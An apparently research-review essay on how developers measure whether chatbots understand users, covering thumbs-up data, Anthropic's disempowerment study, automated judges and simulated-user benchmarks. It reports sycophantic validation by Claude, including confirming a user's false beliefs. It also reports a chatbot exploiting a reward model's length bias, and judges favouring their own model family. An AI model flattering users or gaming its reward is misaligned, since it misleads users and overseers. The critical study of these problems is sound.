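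The models differed more in detecting danger. GPT-5-mini averaged 9.20 for detecting a crisis and GPT-4o averaged 8.41. In a scenario about self-harm by a minor, GPT-4o scored 3.6 in the early turns, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. GPT-5-mini did worse on safe advice because it more often gave advice that, according to the judge, was best left to professionals. Detecting that someone is in danger is part of actual understanding, so GPT-4o, which people mourned for its understanding, may have understood users less well than GPT-5-mini in some of the conversations where it mattered most.

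But this result doesn't refute the protesters, although Keeman and Keeman suggest it does. They tested the smallest GPT-5 model, and nobody who missed GPT-4o rated the replies. They also told every model to "be warm", which could have hidden a difference in default tone, and the scores were so close to the top of the scale that there was little room for a difference to show.

### How users rated risky conversations with Claude

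A study from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, gives a broader view of what users approve of. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations that could lead people to hold less accurate beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values. They call this *situational disempowerment*. A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly rated the potential for disempowerment.

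The study used 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025, about 60% of them with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude Haiku 4.5 first screened out conversations that were not relevant to the question, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each of the three kinds of potential. It also rated conditions that might make harm more likely, such as attachment to the chatbot.

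More than 95% of these ratings fell within one level of the human label. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, since a rating of "mild" counts as a match unless the human chose "severe". The method is better for comparing kinds of conversation than for counting harms.

Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

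Where beliefs were at risk, the most common problem was sycophantic validation, and the most common subject was what somebody else thought or felt. In some conversations, Claude called an absent partner a narcissist. The woman who hung up on her sister might get a similar answer if she asked whether her sister had meant to hurt her. A chatbot can't know that from her account alone, but a confident answer in her favour could make her feel thoroughly understood.

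Sharma and colleagues examined how users rated such conversations, using a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. They classified these interactions in the same way. For all three kinds, interactions with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-ups than the overall average, and the pattern was consistent across subjects.

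A smaller number of transcripts contained signs that the harm had happened. Users who had apparently adopted a false belief still gave more thumbs-ups than average, but those whose actions or judgements had gone against their values gave far fewer. Some of the latter had sent a message that Claude drafted and regretted it ("it wasn't me"), so they knew that something had gone wrong. By contrast, a man who has come to believe in a plot against him thinks Claude helped him see it. Ratings can therefore penalise harms that users notice but reward some that go unnoticed.

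These comparisons are between different conversations, not between two replies to the same message. People who hand their decisions to Claude may trust it more to begin with and approve of whatever it writes. Each click also applied to a whole conversation, so it's unclear which replies prompted it. A flagged conversation doesn't necessarily mean Claude misunderstood the user, because it may have correctly inferred what the user wanted to hear.

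Users' clicks also don't pass straight into a model. Sharma and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each of 360 invented prompts, chosen because they tended to draw out disempowering replies. They used one of Anthropic's reward models to pick the best reply from samples of different sizes. Choosing from more replies made little difference to the share of chosen replies that were disempowering. The reward model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, neither reproduced nor corrected the preference that the clicks suggest. The automated grader sometimes judged near-identical replies differently, so the researchers caution that the true effect may be smaller than they measured.

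OpenAI published a related analysis, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, in 2025 alongside its four-week trial with MIT. Phang and colleagues automatically searched more than 3 million conversations for emotional cues and surveyed more than 4,000 users. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations, and very heavy use was correlated with more self-reported dependence. An average over all users would therefore give little information about the people most attached to ChatGPT.

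### What people take as signs of understanding

Interviews can reveal what people are responding to when they say a chatbot understands them. For *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 Americans in the summer of 2025. The researchers selected people who had at some point found a chatbot empathic. All of the participants used ChatGPT, and most used other chatbots too.

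Participants felt understood when a chatbot did more than repeat their words, for example by working through their situation in depth, remembering something they had mentioned before, asking a perceptive follow-up question or naming a feeling they hadn't stated. One participant described a chatbot that "brought up stuff that I didn't even mention" and seemed to know why they felt a certain way. Another, whose father had died, valued being told that her feelings made sense given what she had said in earlier conversations.

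Users can easily tell whether a chatbot has remembered a detail correctly, but the chatbot also has to bring it up at the right time. A third participant, also bereaved, had wanted empathy when he asked about grief, but he didn't want the chatbot to return to his grief later, when he needed a quick answer to something else. Although the detail was accurate, mentioning it then didn't fit what he wanted, which is a failure of coordination in Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal's sense.

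Unstated feelings are harder to check. If a chatbot tells the woman that she seems ashamed of hanging up, it has correctly identified a feeling she didn't state. If it tells her that deep down she feels unappreciated, she may accept that too, because most people feel unappreciated at some point in a family quarrel. Either remark could strike her as perceptive. The interviews record how such remarks felt, but without something like the slip of paper, they can't show how often the chatbot was right.

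Almost all the participants regarded the chatbot's empathy as a programmed imitation, and most thought it could not share or care about a feeling. They still thought it could understand them, and almost all said they disclosed more when it seemed empathic. People can evidently separate "it understood me" from "it cares about me", which is a reason for questionnaires to ask about each.

### When warmth puts people off

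A few of the same participants had been annoyed when the chatbot offered sympathy after failing at a task. One complained that it "glosses over errors" and attends to the user's irritation instead of the problem. Another felt slightly manipulated and said this made her less open. In these cases the chatbot had identified the emotion correctly, but the person wanted it to fix the mistake.

Bhattacharjee, Suh and colleagues (2026) collected comments from 100 employees of a large American technology company for *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal*. A GPT-4o chatbot asked each of them 11 questions about something stressful. One participant found "the whole mimicking empathy" annoying, and another thought the chatbot was trying too hard. Others liked the same manner, including one who called it "kind" while knowing that the message was automated.

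Some of the complaints were about actual understanding. One participant was asked questions they felt they had already answered. Another pointed out that the chatbot assumed everyone involved was reasonable and wanted a solution, when the other team had already shown otherwise. A warmer tone wouldn't have fixed either problem. But the chatbot was following a fixed sequence, so such failures may be more common there than in ordinary use.

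People who dislike warmth often dislike it only for some purposes. Most of the people Cao and colleagues interviewed wanted empathy in personal conversations but found it distracting when they were looking something up or working. One participant thought empathy could hinder self-improvement, because the chatbot might tell you that you're fine as you are.

Another participant's preferences closely matched the distinction between validation and endorsement. She was happy for a chatbot to agree with her while she vented, but wanted it to stay fairly neutral if she had a problem with her husband. A man in the same study wanted to be told courteously when he was thinking about something the wrong way. One of the technology workers got "lots of validation" and would have preferred a challenge. A chatbot that had learned one style from everyone's average rating would serve these users badly.

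Both studies were small, and neither was designed to estimate how common these views are. Cao and colleagues excluded anyone who had never found a chatbot empathic, so their interviews probably underrepresent people who simply dislike warm chatbots.

### What developers say they measure

Developers' written policies now address some of these problems. OpenAI's Model Spec discourages sycophancy. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic says it wants people to return to Claude as they would to a trusted friend, because the conversations are good for them and not because they feel compelled to.

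When OpenAI released the April update, it was already researching emotional reliance and mirroring, but its release checks covered neither. It later promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about a model's personality block a launch even when A/B results look good. The second promise would have mattered most in April, when the only warning came from people who couldn't quantify their concerns.

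Sharma and colleagues published the scales they used for Claude, which show more fully how a developer can measure perceived understanding and rapport in 2026.

| Quality | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorting beliefs | Lets a small factual error pass | Validates a questionable belief | Confirms a delusion or makes things up |
| Attachment | A pleasant routine | Takes the place of other relationships | The user's identity is bound up with the chatbot |
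| Dependency | Habitual checking | Distress when the chatbot is unavailable | Unable to get through the day without it |

The first scale measures sycophancy and mostly concerns what Claude wrote. The other two depend on what the user wrote. No scale measures warmth, and a kind reply that corrects a false belief would not count against Claude, so the method separates a warm tone from agreement.

The classifier has more trouble with perceived understanding. Its example of moderate attachment is a user who writes "you understand me better than anyone". The scale treats this remark as a warning sign, though a company might be proud to receive it. The user may have found a chatbot that does follow what she means, or she may have stopped talking to the people who could. The classifier processes one conversation at a time, so it often can't distinguish the two.

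### Clicks, departures and returns

Few people rate replies, as the rarity of hearts on Meta's chatbots showed. When so few people click, a small difference in how often pleased and displeased users do so can greatly change the measured approval. Suppose 6,000 out of 10,000 conversations leave the user pleased, and 1% of the pleased users click thumbs-up, which gives 60 clicks. If 3% of the 4,000 displeased users click thumbs-down, they add 120 clicks, and the chatbot appears to have 33% approval. If only 0.5% of them click, they add 20, and approval appears to be 75%, even though the replies are identical.

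Unhappy users may also leave. If 400 of a chatbot's 1,000 users are dissatisfied and half of them stop using it, the share of users who are satisfied rises from 60% to 75% (600 of the remaining 800), even though the chatbot has not improved. Training on the remaining users' clicks would then fit the chatbot more closely to people who already liked it.

The Claude study had a similar problem. Among conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe potential rose during 2025, most sharply around June, soon after the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The newer models could be partly responsible. But Sharma and colleagues note that as models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer people may give feedback on them, and personal conversations would then make up a larger share of the rated ones. Users may also have become more willing to confide. The share also rose within the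 riskiest subjects, so a change in topics can't explain all of the increase.

Counting how often people return avoids the problem of rare clicks but is even harder to interpret. The logs look much the same for someone who gets good advice every evening, someone who opens the app without thinking, and someone who has nobody else to ask, so a measure of engagement would score every return as a success. In about a quarter of the conversations where users seemed moderately or severely dependent on Claude, their other sources of support had collapsed. Some users kept returning after saying they meant to manage alone.

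After the April update, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Asking users later should help identify advice they come to regret, since someone who was pleased with a drafted message on Monday may think differently by Friday. It helps less when users never learn that the advice was bad. The woman's sister, for example, may never tell her that she had been waiting for a call. Most of the people who had acted on a false belief that Claude validated expressed no regret, and they might report being just as satisfied in a survey a month later.

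A better check would be to contact a random sample of users, including people who have stopped using the chatbot, instead of relying on those who click. Researchers would ask them what happened as well as how they felt: whether they rang, what the other person said, and whether they would send the same message again.

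## Automated judges, simulated users and benchmarks

Asking users what happened after a conversation takes weeks, but a training run can need thousands of scores while it is under way, so developers often have a model do the rating. An *automated judge* is a language model that reads a conversation and grades the reply according to written instructions. A *simulated user* is a model that plays the person seeking help and scores how that person feels. A *trained classifier* is usually a smaller model trained on human ratings to score text. All three are cheap to run repeatedly, but they are useful only if their scores match something measured in people.

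### Automated judges compared with experts

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) compared automated judges with experts and crowd workers in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in February 2026. They used 50 conversations from each of four datasets. In each conversation, one party described a personal problem and the other, always a human, tried to help.

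| Dataset | Conversations | What raters judge | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathetic Dialogues | Short chats between crowd workers | Empathy, relevance, fluency | 1 to 5 |
| EPITOME | Reddit posts on mental health, with one reply each | Reacting to, exploring and interpreting feelings | Three levels |
| Perceived Empathy | Situations from the experiment by Yin and colleagues, with one reply each | Nine qualities, such as how understood the reply would make the person feel | 1 to 7 |
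| Lend an Ear | Four-minute chats about a problem at work | Six behaviours, such as asking questions or giving unsolicited advice | 1 to 5 |

The experts were three of the paper's co-authors, all specialists in communication. The models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which gave similar ratings, so the main results use Gemini's. Kumar and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted kappa:

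κ = 1 − (average squared gap between two raters) / (average squared gap expected by chance)

κ measures agreement between two raters, from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement. If the average squared gap between their scores is 0.8, and would be 2 if the scores were matched at random, κ is 1 − 0.8/2 = 0.6. Across the 21 questions, the median κ was 0.58 between pairs of experts, 0.60 between Gemini and the experts, and 0.33 between crowd workers and the experts.

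| Question | Between experts | Gemini and experts | Crowd and experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the supporter encourage the person to say more? | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Would the reply make the person feel understood? | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Did the supporter show understanding by paraphrasing? | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Did the supporter dismiss the person's emotions? | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

*Weighted kappa. The figures between experts are medians of three pairs.*

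Empathy has no answer key, and a model can't match two experts who disagree, so its agreement with experts should be judged against their agreement with each other. On fluency, for instance, Gemini's agreement with experts was only 0.27, but this was within the range for pairs of experts, 0.11 to 0.41.

The more usual method treats the experts' median rating as correct and scores the model on exact matches. This can mislead, because a finer scale leaves more room to be off by one point. On such a measure, individual experts averaged 64 out of 100 for EPITOME's three levels and 32 for the seven-point Perceived Empathy scale. But by kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, they agreed better on Perceived Empathy (0.60) than on EPITOME (0.46).

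Gemini's results don't show that it is as good as an expert. Kumar and colleagues compared it with the median of three experts' ratings, which is steadier than any one expert's, and its instructions included three conversations with expert scores. It also did badly at detecting dismissed emotions, which is worrying in a judge meant to protect people who are upset, although each figure comes from only 50 conversations.

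Crowd workers had trouble recognizing dismissive replies too. When one supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different", the experts considered it dismissive because it treated the person's trouble as something everyone goes through. One crowd worker agreed, but others thought it validated the person's emotions, encouraged them to say more, or showed understanding. Crowd workers also gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. If the raters who supply preference data read replies the same way, they will miss some misunderstandings that an expert would catch.

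The experts barely distinguished between some qualities. For eight of the nine Perceived Empathy questions, their ratings on the other questions predicted at least 90% of the variation in their ratings on each one. A model that matches their "understood" ratings may therefore be reproducing an overall impression that also covers "validated" and "cared for".

### Why Echo-N1 reached a different conclusion

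Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Echo-N1*, concluded that general-purpose models are unreliable judges of both human-likeness and empathy. Their results support the claim about human-likeness much better than the one about empathy. They were training a companion chatbot based on Qwen3-32B and wanted a judge that could tell whether a person or a model had written a given line. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 42% of the time, GPT-5 44% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 51%, about the same as chance. A judge they trained for this was right about 90% of the time.

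In the empathy test, a judge had to choose which of two replies better suited a particular user, given the conversation so far. An answer counted only if the judge chose correctly with the replies in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded on 89% of the standard test and 92% of a second test with replies generated by Kimi K2. The researchers' own 32-billion-parameter judge scored 93% on the standard test and 69% on the second.

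Gemini needed instructions thousands of tokens long, which the researchers had written with psychologists, and its performance collapsed when the researchers shortened them. Instructions this long made Gemini too slow and expensive to use throughout training. That is a good practical reason to train another judge, but it doesn't show that Gemini judged empathy badly.

The 89% may be somewhat inflated, though. Gemini wrote and graded the replies that the researchers used to build their preference data, and the annotators who took part in the original conversations then verified its grades. People asked to verify a grade may accept it even if they would have given a different one.

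The two studies hardly contradict each other, because their tasks differed. Kumar and colleagues asked models to apply written definitions to a conversation. The human-likeness task depended on fine differences in style, which a model can miss even if it can define "encouraging elaboration". The empathy task also required working out what a particular user would prefer, and Gemini still did well on it.

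*Echo-N1* also shows why a judge can pass a test and still be a bad source of rewards. WorldPM, a 72-billion-parameter reward model, scored 98% and 78% on the two empathy tests, higher on both than the researchers' own judge. But when they used WorldPM in training, the chatbot's replies grew to the maximum length. The preferred replies in WorldPM's training data had usually been longer, and the chatbot learned to exploit that. Training with the researchers' own judge was much steadier. A fixed test can easily miss such a weakness because its replies were written before anyone trained a chatbot to score well with that judge.

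### Trained classifiers and a user study

Shi and colleagues trained four versions of a small empathy classifier on about 45,000 texts, including counselling answers, conversations and reactions to news stories. To validate the classifiers, they had people rate replies from 1 to 5 and took the median of three to five ratings for each reply. The raters used the scale very differently but generally agreed on which of two replies to the same question was more empathic. The researchers therefore tested how often each automated scorer picked the same reply as the raters.

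| Scorer | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with instructions | 80% |
| GPT-4o, with instructions | 78% |
| The four trained classifiers | 70–78% |
| An older automatic warmth score | 31% |

The classifiers didn't beat a general-purpose model overall, although one did best on questions with factual answers. The older warmth score, apparently the same one Ibrahim and colleagues used to check that their training had made models warmer, did worse than guessing. Shi and colleagues report that existing evaluators like this one are biased by length. This result doesn't invalidate Ibrahim and colleagues' check, because human raters also found the warm models warmer.

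In the user study, third parties rated replies that GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had written for the study. Half of the comparisons were fairly easy because they paired an empathic reply with a short, neutral one. When Shi and colleagues applied the four classifiers and the two general-purpose judges to three models, the version with warm training scored highest in 17 of 18 comparisons. That could mean that warm training increased empathy, or that all six scorers respond strongly to warm wording. Comparing a warm reply that shows a misunderstanding of the person with a plain reply that shows a correct understanding would help distinguish these explanations.

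### Four benchmarks and one reply

EQ-Bench 3 has 45 scenarios in which a model must infer what people are thinking or feeling and respond appropriately. Another language model grades the responses against a list of criteria and compares them with other models' responses to produce a ranking. ELEPHANT measures sycophancy in social situations, partly by scoring whether a reply validates the user's feelings.

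CounselBench consists of mental-health questions and expert ratings of answers to them. When Shi and colleagues used it, GPT-4o rather than experts graded the new answers. They also found the benchmark too narrow to represent empathy in general. SENSE-7 is a dataset rather than a benchmark, and contains users' own ratings of how empathic an AI seemed in sustained conversations.

If a chatbot told the woman who hung up on her sister, "I can see how much this hurts, and I think you owe her an apology," the measures would probably give quite different results.

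| Measure | Likely mark |
|---|---|
| ELEPHANT's validation score | Validating, because the reply acknowledges her hurt |
| Endorsement, as Zhang, Xie and colleagues labelled it | Not an endorsement, because the reply names a fault |
| EQ-Bench 3 | Good or bad, depending on whether the judge finds the challenge appropriate |
| CounselBench, with an empathy judge | Some credit for warmth, perhaps less for such a brief answer |
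| EPITOME | Credit for reacting to her feelings, none for exploring them |
| Lend an Ear | Credit for validation, but a mark against it for unsolicited advice |
| SENSE-7's method | Whatever the woman herself reports |

ELEPHANT's validation score would put this reply in the same category as "That sounds so painful. You were right to hang up", because both validate her feelings. This is partly why the score didn't reflect the shift in the models that Zhang, Xie and colleagues trained. The score is accurate as a measure of validation and is misleading only when a developer uses it to find out whether a chatbot tells people they are right.

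The reply also fits what she wrote on the slip of paper fairly well, but none of these scores would reflect that, except perhaps her own rating. An outside judge can tell that an apology is reasonable but has no way to know that she had hoped for help with one.

### How a simulated user produces a score

A simulated user reacts to each reply, so it can score a whole conversation. In *RLVER*, the simulator writes out how the chatbot's reply would make its character feel. It then adjusts the character's emotion score and writes the character's next message to match. *RLVER* calls the resulting score a "verifiable" reward, a term usually used for tasks such as mathematics, where a program can compare an answer with the correct one. The simulator's written reasoning makes the score easier to inspect, but the score has no correct answer to be checked against.

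*EIBench* tracks the user's negative emotion and willingness to engage with the chatbot, each on a scale from 0 to 100. Every scenario specifies a starting point, a realistic good outcome and a clear failure. The score on each scale is the fraction of the distance from the starting point to the good outcome that the user covered. If the user moved towards failure instead, the score is the fraction of the distance to failure, as a negative number. The final score is the average of the two.

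Suppose negative emotion starts at 80, with 30 as the good outcome, and willingness to engage starts at 20, with 0 as failure. If the simulated user ends at 55 and 10, then

emotion = (80 − 55) / (80 − 30) = 0.5

engagement = −(20 − 10) / (20 − 0) = −0.5

The average is zero because the chatbot calmed the user but lost some of their trust. Using two scales prevents a better mood from hiding a worse relationship. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro proposed which outcomes count as success and failure, and Qwen3-Max usually generated the changes, so models estimated both the target and the progress towards it.

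In *EIBench* scenarios where the chatbot has to hold a boundary under pressure, all 15 models tested left the simulated user in a worse state than at the start. They did better at comforting users and building rapport, where warmth alone can achieve more.

### Have the scores been checked against people?

*Sentient Agent as a Judge* (2025), which introduced the simulator used in *RLVER*, reports that the simulator's emotion scores agree with the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, an established questionnaire about the quality of relationships. But DeepSeek-V3 completed this check by comparing 12 questionnaire statements with the simulated user's generated thoughts. The check therefore shows that one model's text fits another model's score, without measuring how any person felt about a conversation.

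*EIBench* has better evidence, from people who talked to pairs of anonymous models using the same scenarios and chose the one that handled the situation better. Their ranking correlated at .82 with the ranking from simulated users run on Qwen3-Max and at .70 with the ranking from those run on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The simulated users therefore broadly reproduced the human ranking, but they seem to have given less weight than people did to some aspects of tone, such as Gemini's tendency to present a problem as something to work out together.

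A good ranking doesn't show that a simulator can score individual conversations. Suppose that people and a simulator agree exactly on how good each model is, but that differences between models account for only 4% of the variation in their scores. If the other 96% is unrelated, their scores for a single conversation correlate at just .04. Averaging over 213 conversations, the number of test scenarios in *EIBench*, removes most of the unrelated variation:

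correlation of averages = 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.96 / 213) ≈ .90

So a simulator could help people choose between chatbots even if it is almost useless for judging whether one conversation went well. Training has a similar problem because each reward applies to a particular conversation, though errors that aren't consistently too high or too low can average out over many conversations.

*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) reports the more direct kind of check. Simulators rated each turn of 909 conversations between people and AI assistants, and the researchers compared the average with the user's own rating of the assistant. Ratings from simulators trained for the purpose correlated better with users' ratings than those from simulators that only had instructions. But these users wanted maths tutoring or help with a document, so their satisfaction probably depended more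 on progress with the task than on feeling understood.

Other work suggests that simulated users tend to be too agreeable. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 practical tasks. The simulators cooperated too readily, showed too little frustration or ambiguity, and gave more positive feedback than people did, so assistants succeeded more often with them than with real users.

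There is much less evidence from emotional support. In *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (2025), peer supporters talked to a simulated client, and two of them found it unusually cooperative or emotionally stable. Another said that real people "just blurt things out". If simulated clients explain themselves too clearly and keep cooperating after poor guesses, a chatbot trained on them gets little practice at working out what someone means.

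### One model family in several roles

Using the same family of models to write replies and to judge them creates another problem. *EIBench* shows this clearly because it ran the same test with two simulators and also asked people.

| Chatbot | Rank with Qwen3-Max as the user | Rank with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the user | Rank according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 3 | 11 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 10 | 2 | 9 |
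| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 | 5 | 1 |

*Ranks among 15 models.*

Each simulator ranked its own model far higher than the other simulator or the people did. With the self-scored models left out, the two simulators' rankings had a correlation of .93. The bias probably arises because the replies a model rates as comforting resemble the ones it writes. If so, the simulators could also agree because many models rate similar replies highly.

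Training can instill the judge's preferences in a chatbot even when the two come from different model families. *EIBench* reports that training Qwen3-8B with Qwen3-Max as the user raised its score from −22.4 to +22.4. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro played the user instead, the trained model scored +16.6, compared with −23.7 before training, so most of the improvement carried over. The gain shrank most in the scenes about comfort and rapport, where a simulator's preference for warm wording may matter most.

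The main results of *RLVER* lack this check, since DeepSeek-V3 played the user throughout. Zhang, Sun and colleagues separated some of the roles. In their final test, one model played the user without access to the scoring criteria, and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the conversation. The trained chatbot succeeded in 14 of 30 scenarios, while the original Qwen3-32B succeeded in none. But Gemini had also written the replies that the chatbot was trained to surpass and graded the data used to train the chatbot's empathy judge. The chatbot may therefore have succeeded partly because it learned to produce replies that Gemini scores highly.

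Using judges from several model families and excluding each judge's ratings of its own family reduces the most obvious bias, which is toward their own models. It can't remove a bias that all the judges share, such as one toward long, sympathetic replies, so the developer still needs people to rate some of the same conversations.

### Average readers and individual recipients

Automated judges can approximate third-party ratings. Kumar and colleagues showed this for experts rating replies written by humans, and Shi and colleagues showed it for ordinary readers choosing between model-written replies. Neither result shows that an automated judge can predict how an individual recipient felt about a reply.

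The study by Kumar and colleagues suggests that a model that closely follows experts' ratings may be no better than the experts at predicting how recipients feel. In the Perceived Empathy dataset, the people who had described their situations also rated the replies. The experts' agreement with these recipients had a median of only 0.11 on the six questions that both answered, while the median for crowd workers was 0.33. The study's main results don't include a corresponding figure for Gemini.

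Kumar and colleagues suggest that the recipients and the crowd workers may both have been too generous, which would make them look more alike than they were. Kappa also counts a difference in strictness as disagreement. If an expert rates two replies 3 and 4 and a recipient rates them 5 and 6, they agree on the order, but the two-point gap lowers kappa. Calculating correlations as well would show whether the experts had misjudged the recipients or were only stricter.

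In *Echo-N1*, the annotators who verified Gemini's grades had taken part in the original conversations, so its empathy test comes closer to recipients' own preferences. However, they were checking suggested grades for a dataset, not reporting how a reply had made them feel. None of these studies shows that a model can predict how understood one person felt after a real, upsetting conversation.

Testing this would require conversations rated by the users themselves, as in SENSE-7. A model would predict the user's rating from each conversation, and researchers would compare its error with the error from always guessing that user's usual rating. Without that comparison, a model could look accurate just by identifying which users tend to give high scores.

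Even a perfect prediction would measure only perceived understanding. Simulated users could be more useful for measuring actual understanding, because each character has a hidden intention. Judges could use Ickes's method to score the chatbot's interpretation against that intention, whether or not the character's mood improved. The scores would be informative about how well the chatbot understands real people only if the characters were as vague and inconsistent about what they wanted as real people often are.
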